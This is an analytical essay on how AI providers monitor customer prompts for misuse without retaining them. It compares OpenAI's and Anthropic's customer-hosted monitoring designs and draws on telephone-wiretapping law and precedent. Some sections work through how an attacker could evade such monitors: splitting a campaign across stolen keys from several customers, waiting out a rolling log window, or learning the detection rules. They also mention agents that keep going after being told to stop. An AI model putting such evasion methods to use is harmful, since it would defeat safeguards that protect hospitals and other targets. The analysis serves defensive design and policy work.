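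Penney's evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The downward trend appears only when he leaves out the Hamas article. His article counts also covered only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones, according to *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost. He compared these counts with figures for the whole site, which he describes as covering all platforms, so a shift to phones could look like a growing reluctance to read about terrorism. A gradual shift to phones would not explain the sudden drop in June. Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and privacy tools, which Penney discusses, found that people changed their behaviour after the revelations but that the changes "faded quickly".

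Both main studies measured fear of a government, but people may react to companies too. After Google began combining users' data across its services in March 2012, searches for sensitive terms fell by 3–7% relative to searches for ordinary terms, for a month or two.

The effect could be larger for chatbots, because people explain their circumstances to them in full sentences. It could also be smaller, because people may be less willing to give up a useful answer than an encyclopedia page. Even a modest effect would matter if it deterred the people who most need an answer. A nurse who decides not to ask about a dangerous overdose loses more than someone who skips an article about dirty bombs.

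### How customers met the June rule

Businesses reacted to Anthropic's rule within a day. On 10 June 2026 Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the new terms, because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* noted that Microsoft was selling the same model to its own customers at the time. Microsoft could reasonably do both, because its staff handle other companies' secrets and a seller can leave its customers to judge a risk for themselves.

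The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests AI reasoning with puzzles, which work only if nobody has prepared a model for them. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires zero data retention from every provider whose models it tests on unpublished puzzles. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The foundation later gave Fable-class models a score of around 20% on its newest test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It evidently found terms it could accept or used puzzles it was willing to expose.

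The foundation would not rely on Anthropic's promise not to train new Claude models on retained data. It is cautious even about ZDR, calling the puzzles "semi-private" because some may leak whenever it sends them to an outside company, and it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. The refusal also shows a problem that has little to do with privacy, since outsiders who check a company's claims about its models may need to keep their questions secret from that company.

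Banks, hospitals and law firms formed the largest group of objectors. They hold other people's information, and a patient or a client in a lawsuit has usually not agreed to let an AI company keep it for a month. Anthropic discussed the rule with more than 100 enterprise customers and reported that they generally understood the security reasons, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

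Willing goes further and says that such storage violates the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. That is too sweeping, since the regulation lets a company store personal data with an outside contractor if the contract and safeguards meet its conditions. But the rule did make compliance harder and riskier, which deterred many firms.

These reactions are good evidence that some customers value ZDR highly, but weaker evidence that storage is dangerous. Corporate lawyers tend to be cautious about any new term, and refusing to buy is also a bargaining tactic.

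### Short windows, access logs and contracts

Anthropic's defenders can reply that most of this danger is hypothetical and that prompt deletion and access records limit the rest. Anthropic would also face lawsuits and lose business if it broke its contracts. Companies already trust cloud providers with their email and files, which are at least as sensitive as their prompts.

The one-month retention window limits what an intruder could steal or a court could demand. It does less to limit aggregation, because the provider always holds the most recent month of queries, which a rival would most want to read. Older material also re-enters the log whenever an employee uploads an old file or an agent resends a long conversation. A window works only if it covers every copy of the log, and AOL's did not.

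Access records, for their part, deter snooping by individual employees but not a change of policy by their managers.

Whether contracts protect customers depends on whether those customers can switch providers. In the summer of 2026 they could. OpenAI was offering ZDR on its best models, and within three months Anthropic had promised large customers a different system. This counts against the bleaker predictions about concentrated power, and Dinneen and Vagle accept that labs could not coerce businesses if several leading labs continued to have similarly capable models. Their argument would be stronger if one lab pulled far ahead. It also applies more strongly to small firms and individuals, who have far less bargaining power than a bank.

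*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that customers expect cloud companies to leave their data alone unless a warrant or similar legal process requires otherwise, while AI companies routinely search prompts and decide for themselves what counts as unsafe. The article appeared in Andrew Ng's newsletter, which discloses that he sits on Amazon's board. Amazon and Google also scan some AI traffic for misuse, so the contrast is clearer for email and files than for prompts.

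The critics' strictest demand, that a provider should be unable to read prompts at all, would also rule out zero data retention (ZDR), because the provider's software has to read a prompt to answer it. Most business customers accept an automated check of each request as it passes, but object to the provider holding a searchable record. Short retention periods and access logs do least to answer this objection. Without some shared record, however, an attacker who spreads 500 attempts over 25 accounts will probably get through.

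## The case for monitoring that the customer hosts

A provider can check its customers' prompts and replies for signs of misuse without holding them. OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems that do this within two weeks of each other in 2026. In both, customers can keep the text in storage they control, and the provider's software scans it there without the provider's staff seeing it.

An antivirus supplier writes the detection rules, but the program can scan a customer's files without the supplier seeing them. If AI monitoring could work this way, a curious employee at the provider would have no queries to browse, and an intruder would find no archive of customers' queries from the past month.

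Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, saw the August dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI as one about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible because security companies have worked from derived signals for a generation, but he expects verifying it to be the hard part.

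### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. When an insurer's claims software sends a request, the model answers and the existing checks score that request individually. The prompt and reply then stay on infrastructure that the insurer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards or an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop.

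When the software finds such a pattern, the insurer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, according to the diagram in OpenAI's announcement, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The insurer can look up the requests behind the alert in its own systems and can show them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI also described a second version, for customers who would rather not run their own storage. OpenAI stores the text on its own servers, but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them.

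OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to the paper's Appendix A. The documentation also lists the system as a form of zero data retention (ZDR) and includes a set-up guide. Customers must configure their own storage. Microsoft and Databricks, a data software company, were among the early testers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

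The documentation also makes a large exception. OpenAI may declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, and need only give written notice in advance. It then keeps that customer's text in encrypted logs on its own servers, under an arrangement called Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), and no person reviews the logs unless the law requires it. The documentation does not mention customer-controlled keys for these logs and leaves further detail to the white paper. So a customer who chose OpenAI in order to keep its own logs could later lose that right.

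Private Retention also has a weakness as a safeguard. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of the remaining requests, which suggests it doesn't keep everything. If the sample were one request in ten, an attack made of 30 harmless-looking requests would leave about three in the log.

### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, twelve weeks after it introduced the 30-day rule. Regulated firms had objected less to the review itself than to having Anthropic do it. A law firm, for example, has cleared some of its own staff to read privileged papers, but not Anthropic's reviewers. Accepting Anthropic as another company that stores sensitive data also meant notifying clients and reworking contracts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

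Some of the largest American banks influenced the design. Their security chiefs belong to an industry group, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, and eight of its members helped Anthropic define what a large bank would need. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to listen. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock market listing. OpenAI had also just offered the same customers a way to avoid the problem.

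Under EFS, prompts and replies go into the customer's own cloud storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into an internal database. When it finds something, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team collects the case and investigates (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

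On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon is therefore trusting Amazon, more than Anthropic, to keep people from reading its data. According to Anthropic's announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that wants all three has to enable each one.

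The system reached its first customers in late November. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported on 23 November that enterprises could keep the data on their own servers. The next day, Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) described a deployment to the first customers, and Pogorelec called it a public beta. Support for Microsoft's cloud platform, Foundry, was still to come.

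While they waited, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. AWS set this arrangement to end on 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock. So for almost three months, some of Anthropic's largest customers could use its most capable generally available models with only single-request checks, despite the risk of stolen keys.

| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
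|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Stage in November 2026 | Listed in the developer documentation, for approved customers | Public beta, for eligible organisations |
| Where the logs sit | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers under Private Retention | The customer's cloud storage, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the keys | The customer; the August preview promised the same for text on OpenAI's servers | The customer, if it chooses this option |
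| What runs over the logs | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments |
| What signal leaves | A full alert, and a separate label with category and severity | A Safety Case without prompts or replies |
| Who receives it | The customer gets the alert, OpenAI the label | The customer |
| Who decides on enforcement | OpenAI | The customer responds to the flag; Anthropic's usage policy still applies |
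| When the provider's staff may read text | Images of suspected child abuse; text the customer shares; flagged text if OpenAI withdraws ZDR over a severe risk | Never, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

OpenAI can still punish misuse but gives up the evidence of it. Anthropic goes further and leaves the customer to act on flags too. This suits a bank with its own security department, but it assumes that the customer is honest.

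### Keys, sealed hardware and summaries

Both companies rely on customer-managed keys. The customer creates an encryption key in a key service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and lets the provider's software use it. The service records each use in the customer's audit log, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*. If the customer withdraws permission, the provider can no longer decrypt the stored text.

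Such a key protects the text from a thief who copies the disks and from an employee who can reach the storage but not the key. But the monitoring program has to decrypt the text to search it, so an engineer who could alter that program could make it save the decrypted text to a file.

Secure hardware is a defence against that engineer. The processor computes a short code from the exact program in its isolated memory and signs the code with a key built into the chip. The customer's key service can release the decryption key only if this code matches that of a program the customer has approved. If the engineer adds a line that copies text, the code changes and the altered program gets no key. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, which describes the system for the app's AI features, treats this check as a way to enforce limits on what data may be used for, because nobody can replace the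 approved program unnoticed.

Providers have their own reason to build such systems, because a lab worried about spies wants its model to be unreadable on a machine that somebody has broken into. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers protecting both the model and customers' data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that Apple, Google and Meta already use this kind of design, but that users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

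Summaries such as those from Anthropic's Clio hide individuals from the provider's analysts. A model extracts the topic of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group. Clio then discards groups that contain too few accounts, and another automated check looks for any remaining private details. Tamkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the tool in *Clio*, tested it on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

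Clio has also caught misuse that no single conversation revealed. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines from similarly built prompts. To remove the accounts, the company had to trace the grouped conversations back to them, so the summaries did not stay anonymous for safety work. Clio could find the network only because it had conversations from all the accounts in one place, which customer-hosted storage is meant to prevent. Clio also relies on a model to judge which details identify someone, which is a weaker privacy guarantee than a mathematical one.

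A score of 94% for sorting topics is weak evidence of how well software spots a patient attacker. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement gives the share of attacks its new system catches, or the share of honest customers it wrongly flags.

### A campaign split across three customers

Suppose a thief who plans to extort money from a hospital group has stolen keys from an insurer, a retailer and a shipping company, all of which host their own monitoring. The thief uses the insurer's key to ask about a weakness in the hospital's remote-access software, and the shipping company's key to ask how to switch off the hospital's backups. The thief uses the retailer's key to ask for a program that copies itself between machines, and describes it as a tool for administrators. Each company's storage then holds only one of the three requests.

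Suppose also that only one in 100,000 sets of requests like these belongs to an attack, and that each third is 50 times as likely to come from an attacker as from someone doing ordinary work. The odds of an attack are then roughly:

one store: 1/100,000 × 50 = 1/2,000

all three stores: 1/100,000 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 1.25

Software with access to only one of the three stores estimates a 0.05% chance of an attack. If it has access to all three and can link them, the estimate rises to about 56%, provided the evidence in each store is independent. An alarm set to go off at 0.05% would flag about 2,000 honest users for every attacker, so a sensible system sends no alert from any single store.

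The provider could ask every store to report weak suspicions too, using OpenAI's category and severity labels. Suppose it has 50,000 business customers, and 1% of them do something each week that looks faintly like hacking. It would receive 500 innocent reports marked "cyber, low" along with the three that matter. Those 503 reports can form about 21 million groups of three, and the labels would not show which group is the right one. Timing would not help much, since 500 reports a week is about three an hour.

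Even if the provider stores no text, it still has metadata showing when each request arrived and from which network address. If the thief sends all three sets of requests from one rented server, the provider can link them. A careful thief would rent a separate server for each set. Even then, each victim might notice through its own monitoring that its key is in use from an unfamiliar address, which would stop one third of the campaign without revealing the other two thirds.

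The provider could also add one more field to the report: a scrambled code for the organisation that the requests mention. The same name always produces the same code, so three reports about the hospital would match even though nobody had read its name. If the innocent reports were spread evenly over 10,000 organisations, the expected number of accidental three-way matches would be about 0.2 a week:

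20.7 million groups of three honest reports ÷ 10,000² ≈ 0.2

With one false match every five weeks or so, the real one would stand out. In practice there would be more false matches, because many innocent reports would mention the same few software companies. The thief could also avoid naming the hospital. The code would expose customers too, because anyone able to produce the codes could compute one for every company on the stock exchange and learn which customers were asking about which firms. That could reveal an investment bank's plans for a takeover.

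Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, could let software match requests that the thief had reworded, but they would leak more than a simpler code. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings, so sending out embeddings of short prompts is close to sending out the prompts themselves.

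Secure hardware is the best solution to this dilemma. An approved program could read all three stores inside isolated memory, compare the requests and release only one warning. It would detect the campaign about as well as a central log would, and no employee would see the text. But all three customers would have to agree to have their data processed on the same machine, and banks and law firms could well refuse. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the threats it wants to catch, and Anthropic says that attacks can unfold across many accounts. Neither company explained in its announcement how its system would connect different customers' accounts.

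### When the customer is the attacker

Under Anthropic's design, the warning about an attack goes to the organisation whose account the attack came from. That works well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the organisation's security team wants to catch them and knows the business better than Anthropic does. But if the organisation is a front for criminals, the warning goes to the criminals, who can then change their methods.

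Anthropic relies on screening applicants to keep such customers out. An organisation must apply for EFS, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form does not guarantee access. A front company that fails the screening gets the ordinary terms, under which Anthropic or its cloud partner holds the logs.

The check is less useful when the customer resells access. Software companies such as Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, and Snowflake, which stores other firms' data, build products on Claude and took part in the design. A criminal could sign up with a company like these, whose identity checks may be looser than Anthropic's. The company would get the alert and have little reason to protect the criminal, but it might hesitate to drop a well-paying client over an ambiguous report.

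OpenAI is better placed here, because it receives its own signal and can suspend an account even if the customer disagrees. It can also withdraw ZDR over a severe risk, but it has to give written notice first, which would give a guilty customer time to stop.

A dishonest customer could also delete or edit its logs. To detect this, the provider can keep a hash of each log entry, which is a short code computed from the entry when it is made. If someone later changes the entry, it will no longer match its hash. The provider could not recover the missing text, but it would know that the logs had been altered and could cut off the account. It could also cut off a customer that withdrew its encryption key.

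Deletion is harder to police if the rules allow it. According to The Stack, a technology news site, customers will store EFS data under their own retention policies. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic did not disclose in September how long its rolling window was. An attacker who knew the window's length could wait for it to pass between the steps of an attack.

### Alerts that the provider cannot check

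OpenAI has to decide what to do about a label that amounts to "cyber, high". Suppose it monitors 10,000 customers, five of which harbour an attacker, and its software catches four of the five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. OpenAI would then receive about 104 alerts, about 100 of them false, and could not tell which by reading the requests. If it suspended every flagged customer, it would cut off about 25 honest firms for each one that harboured an attacker. If it waited for customers to explain the activity, the attackers could offer an explanation too.

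When Anthropic's system flags requests from the consultant hired to test a client's defences, the consultant's employer opens them, finds the contract and closes the case without needing to involve Anthropic. Under OpenAI's system, the employer may have to send OpenAI some of the requests to show that the work was authorised. Firms with the most sensitive work would find it hardest to appeal, because they could not share the text that would clear them.

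Both companies also lose a way to improve their filters. Anthropic does not use EFS data to train its models or classifiers, as Pogorelec notes, so when the software wrongly flags a hospital laboratory, nobody at Anthropic sees what caused the error. The laboratory can dismiss the alert, but the same mistake could recur at another laboratory. Customers could help by volunteering examples of false alarms, but Anthropic would learn nothing from them about the attacks that its software missed.

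Gogia concludes that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. Storage is the cheap part. A firm that sends a million 40-kilobyte requests a day would accumulate 1.2 terabytes in 30 days. Storing that much for a month at about two cents per gigabyte would cost around $24, before charges for reading and writing. The firm also needs people who can judge whether an alert about a possible biological weapon is serious.

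### Taking the provider's word

Customers who host their own logs can check some of what the provider does. Their cloud company can record in an audit log every time the monitoring program opens a file or uses the decryption key. If the program normally reads new entries once an hour and one night reads the whole month's entries, the customer can see that and ask why. But the audit log does not show what the program did with the text after decrypting it.

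Attestation could close much of that gap, but neither announcement offered it to customers. Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds private infrastructure, lists software updates and incidents among the unsolved problems. When a provider finds a new kind of attack, it wants to change its detection program at once. If every customer has to approve the new version first, the attack continues in the meantime, but if the provider can approve its own updates, customers have to trust the provider again.

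Somebody also has to read the approved program, because the processor can prove which program is running but not that it reports only serious misuse. A monitoring program that also flagged any mention of a rival lab would still pass attestation. Outside auditors could look for rules like that, but an attacker who obtained the program's rules could learn how to avoid detection, so the provider has a legitimate reason to keep them secret.

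Even with a perfect monitoring system, the model has to process each request as it arrives, and a dishonest provider could copy the text then without touching the customer's storage. Customer-hosted logs protect better against what happens later. If new managers take over the provider or an intruder breaks in, the past month's text is not on its servers, and the customer can withdraw the key before anyone changes the monitoring program. This is very useful to a customer who trusts the provider today but isn't sure about next year.

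### Individuals and small firms

Neither system covers the people with the least bargaining power. Private Safety Processing does not extend to ChatGPT's consumer plans, and Anthropic's June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its most capable models, according to PYMNTS. The customers Anthropic consulted about EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100, and Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers.

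Small firms may struggle to get even the older protections. In May 2026 a developer named Shane complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Zero Data Retention (ZDR) request*, that a request for ZDR had gone unacknowledged for four business days and was delaying a product launch. A larger customer, such as a bank, would have had an account manager to call. One slow reply proves little, though, and the developer later closed the thread.

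The exclusion is partly practical, since a freelance journalist has no cloud storage account to connect and no security team to receive a Safety Case. It also results from the admission check Anthropic uses to keep out criminals, which excludes anyone Anthropic has not had reason to vet. If Anthropic let every subscriber host their own logs, an attacker could open 25 accounts and receive the alerts for all of them.

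OpenAI's second version would suit individuals better, because the provider supplies the storage and the customer needs only a key, which an app could manage. The provider would still receive a label when something looked wrong. Meta has built private processing into WhatsApp, whose users run no servers, so the hardware can serve consumers. Large businesses got their own systems after they refused to buy on the old terms, but a single subscriber who refuses has little effect on a provider's revenue.

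## The case for legal limits on provider monitoring

A law could protect individuals and small firms without requiring them to bargain with providers. It would let providers look for misuse, but legislators would decide how much a provider may read and what else it may do with what it finds. It would also bind every provider, so a company that accepted strict rules would not lose customers to a rival that refused. The closest precedent is the American telephone industry, where AT&T long decided for itself when to listen to its customers' calls, until Congress set limits.

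### Project Greenstar

In the 1960s, AT&T's long-distance network controlled calls with tones sent over the same line as the callers' voices. A small electronic device called a "blue box" imitated those tones, so a caller could phone across the country without the billing equipment recording a charge.

AT&T began Project Greenstar in 1962 to find out how common this fraud was, according to The Verge's *Their only crime was curiosity*, an interview with the historian Phil Lapsley. The company wanted to know whether the problem justified spending a billion dollars on the network or whether only 20 people knew the trick. Machines at major switching centres sampled calls at random and compared the tones on each line with those the network had produced. If they didn't match, the machine taped the first 90 seconds of the call. AT&T soon also used the results to find suspects.

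Greenstar eventually tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them, or about one in 22, according to Lapsley. The number of convictions that followed is less clear. William Caming, AT&T's lawyer for privacy and fraud, told a federal wiretapping commission in the 1970s that the company had been involved in about a thousand cases over the previous decade, according to testimony reprinted in Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991). But he was counting cases rather than convictions, and he included cases that did not begin with Greenstar.

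It does allow a rough upper limit on the share of recordings tied to these cases. A grand jury indicted one suspect, the financier Bernard Cornfeld, over 344 calls to Europe. Even if all thousand cases had involved that many calls, and Greenstar had taped every one, they would account for less than a quarter of the recordings. The rest were innocent calls or fraudulent ones that never led to a case.

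The public learned of Greenstar from congressional hearings in 1975, although prosecutors had already brought cases based on its data. Caming had concluded that the project was legal. Lapsley told The Verge that AT&T kept it secret because fraudsters would otherwise have found a way around it and spoiled the statistics. AI providers have a similar reason to hide their detection rules, but a provider can announce that it monitors without revealing how, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

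### Catching fraud without listening

A smaller company, Central Telephone in Las Vegas, caught blue-box users mainly from call records. In 1973 its staff searched computer printouts for implausible calls to toll-free numbers, such as a half-hour call to an airline's information desk. They then attached a device to the suspect's line to record its signals.

Over six months the company gave the FBI about 32 numbers. Five cases led to indictments, prosecutors declined seven, and some searches found no device. In one declined case, a man had built a box two and a half feet long, which his wife used to call her mother once a week.

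Caming agreed with the other witnesses that this would be much harder in a big city, where agents could not reach the right apartment within minutes. Cornfeld's house had about 90 rooms, and people came and went constantly. Investigators caught a secretary using a blue box there, and Caming said they could not have identified the caller without a very limited voice recording.

The Las Vegas cases suggest that a provider should start with metadata and turn to content only when metadata can't settle the question. AT&T had moved in that direction by 1978, when it said it taped a small part of a call only once it was certain of fraud, according to the newspaper article *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*. Engineers eventually closed the loopholes that blue boxes exploited, and the fraud largely disappeared, but AI providers have no comparable fix for jailbreaking.

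### The limits that Congress set

Before 1968, American courts disagreed about whether a telephone company could tap its own customers. A dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969) describes one dispute. A telephone company suspected Kenneth Hanna of using a blue box, and a device that recorded no speech confirmed that the tone a blue box makes was on his line. Security staff then connected a tape recorder to the line for about three weeks. It started whenever the tone appeared and stopped after 35 to 45 seconds.

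The company told the FBI about the tapes and gave them to a grand jury. Hanna was convicted of illegal gambling as well as telephone fraud, and all the evidence came from the tap. So a company that listened to protect its revenue ended up supplying evidence of an unrelated crime.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Hanna's appeal. Justice Abe Fortas, who wanted to hear it, pointed to another court's ruling that a telephone company must stop tapping once it has ample evidence of fraud. That ruling limits monitoring to what its purpose requires. Under the same rule, an AI provider's staff would have to stop reading an account's unrelated queries once they had established that the account was being used to attack a hospital.

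In 1966, senators were questioning AT&T about "service observing", in which staff listened to customers' calls to check quality. U.S. Senate records include AT&T's testimony from that September and an October letter about changing the practice in Boston. AT&T had begun Greenstar in 1962, and the project stayed secret until 1975.

The Wiretap Act of 1968 made it a crime to intercept communications without authority, with an exception for the companies that carry them. Under 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(i), a provider's staff may intercept, disclose or use a communication in the normal course of their work, but only as "a necessary incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The Act also bars telephone companies from using "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or quality checks.

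A telephone company can therefore investigate a line on which it has detected a blue box, but it cannot sample everyone's conversations to find one. Greenstar's random sampling is hard to reconcile with that rule, although AT&T might have argued that its machines checked only tones until something looked suspicious. Fortas doubted that the new Act would permit even the tap on Hanna's line.

### Limits on what a company does with the information

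Congress later limited how carriers use what they learn in the ordinary course of business. Since 1996, Section 222 of the Communications Act has required carriers to protect the confidentiality of information about customers, equipment makers and other carriers. It covers records such as whom a customer called, when and from where, and has exceptions for investigating fraud, as Salem Press notes.

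The section lists what a carrier may do with identifiable customer records and allows anything else only if the customer approves or the law requires it. Dinneen and Vagle advise businesses to write their AI contracts the same way, listing permitted uses rather than forbidden ones. That would stop a provider from exploiting the difference between "training" a model and "testing" it. A small firm could not negotiate such a clause, but a statute would give it the same protection.

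Section 222(b) limits how carriers may use information they have to exchange with rivals, for example when a customer switches carriers but keeps the same number. A carrier that receives such information in order to provide a service may use it only for that purpose, and not for its own marketing. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the section, ordered Verizon to stop using rivals' transfer requests to make last-minute offers to departing customers. An appeals court upheld the order the next year.

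AI companies are in a similar position when they supply their competitors. Suppose a start-up builds a legal research tool on Claude, while Anthropic also sells Claude directly to law firms. The start-up has to send Anthropic its users' questions. A rule like 222(b) would let Anthropic answer those questions and check them for misuse, but not use them to work out which law firms to approach.

Section 222 even covers some anonymous statistics. A local telephone company that uses aggregate customer data for other purposes, such as planning a new product, must offer the same data to others on reasonable terms. Under a similar rule, an AI provider that used summaries of its customers' activity to choose its next product would have to share those summaries with competitors. That would remove much of the advantage of having them, but would also spread information that customers might prefer nobody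 had.

The FCC's largest recent test of section 222 concerned mobile phone location data. Carriers had contracts with data brokers that let third parties find out where customers were. The FCC investigated after news reports revealed security breaches in these programmes, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*. In 2024 it imposed penalties on several carriers, including roughly $57 million on AT&T and $47 million on Verizon.

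AT&T and Verizon paid their FCC penalties and then sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's penalty and another upheld Verizon's (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders*, 2026). On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC.

The FCC's victory was narrower than that vote suggests. The Court reasoned that an FCC order creates no obligation to pay and that the government still has to prove its case, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). A carrier that refuses to pay can therefore wait for the Justice Department to sue, and then have a jury decide.

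### Which rules reach AI providers

Section 222 applies to telecommunications carriers, and a company that answers questions with a model isn't one. The Wiretap Act applies more widely but does little to restrict AI providers, because a party to a communication may generally record it, and the provider can argue that it is one. Customers also usually consent to monitoring when they accept the provider's terms.

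Stored logs have even less protection against the company that holds them. American courts have generally treated "interception" as capturing a message in transit, so searching last week's prompts would not count as interception. A companion law on stored communications exempts access that the provider authorises.

The ban on random monitoring covers only "wire communications", which the Act defines as those containing a human voice. Congress extended the Act to electronic messages in 1986 but did not extend the ban to them. OpenAI's Private Retention logs can include a sample of unflagged requests, which is the current practice closest to Greenstar's sampling. The ban would not apply to typed requests in that sample, but it is less clear whether it would apply to requests spoken to a model.

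State law may be stricter. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies such as Verizon sued Google under California's wiretapping law because its AI had processed their calls. In 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, reasoning that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes. On that reasoning, a provider that promises not to use customers' data might still be liable if it is able to use it. The ruling was preliminary, and other judges have read the law more narrowly.

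The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any AI company that deceives its customers, so a provider that secretly trained on prompts after promising not to would be breaking the law. But the FTC mostly enforces promises that companies choose to make, and a company can avoid enforcement by promising less.

European law sets limits that don't depend on the provider's promises. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must have a legal ground for handling personal data, collect no more than its purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

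The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use data, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. When an insurer sends a claimant's file to a model, the insurer is normally the controller and the provider its processor. If the provider then searches the file for misuse on its own initiative, it is arguably a controller for that search and needs its own legal ground.

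Under the GDPR, preventing fraud can qualify as a "legitimate interest", and a provider could argue that preventing cyberattacks does too. Medical information needs a further justification, such as a law permitting its use for reasons of substantial public interest. A statute on AI monitoring could provide that justification, so clear legal limits might help providers as well as customers. But the GDPR protects only information about people, so it would not cover a manufacturer's secret formula.

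The EU's ePrivacy Directive is closer to American wiretapping law. It forbids outsiders to listen to, store or otherwise monitor communications without the users' consent, unless a law allows it. Since the end of 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail, and in 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exemption so those services could keep scanning for child abuse. The directive defines a messaging service as one for exchanges between people, so it probably doesn't cover a person's chat with a model.

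Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, comes close to section 222(b). It forbids the largest platforms from using their business users' private data to compete with them, and it grew partly out of an investigation into whether Amazon used sellers' private sales data this way. But Dinneen and Vagle point out that the European Commission left AI services off the list of services the Act covers.

| Rule | What it restricts | Does it reach AI providers? |
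|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act, general rule | Interception without consent or another exception | Yes, but consent and the provider's part in the chat usually make monitoring lawful |
| Wiretap Act, random monitoring | Sampling of customers' calls | Not for typed requests; unclear for speech |
| Section 222 | Carriers' use of customers' and rivals' information | No |
| FTC Act | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Yes, mainly by enforcing the provider's own promises |
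| GDPR | Use and storage of personal data | Yes, when it applies to the people or companies involved |
| ePrivacy Directive | Monitoring of messages between people | Probably not for chats with a model |
| Digital Markets Act | Large platforms' use of business users' data to compete | Not for AI services as such |

### Laws that encourage more monitoring

Other laws give AI companies reasons to watch their customers more closely. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The Act's code of practice also calls for them to keep monitoring their models after release. Neither requires companies to store prompts for 30 days, but a company that stored none would find it harder to show that it had monitored for these risks.

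The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software that prices health insurance, go further by requiring companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The logs record what the system did and need not contain every word of a request. But the minimum is about six times Anthropic's 30 days, and the GDPR requires the same companies to delete personal data as soon as they can.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It doesn't require them to search prompts. New York requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts. They can hardly detect such users without analysing what users write, but a classifier could do this in real time without the company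 storing a log.

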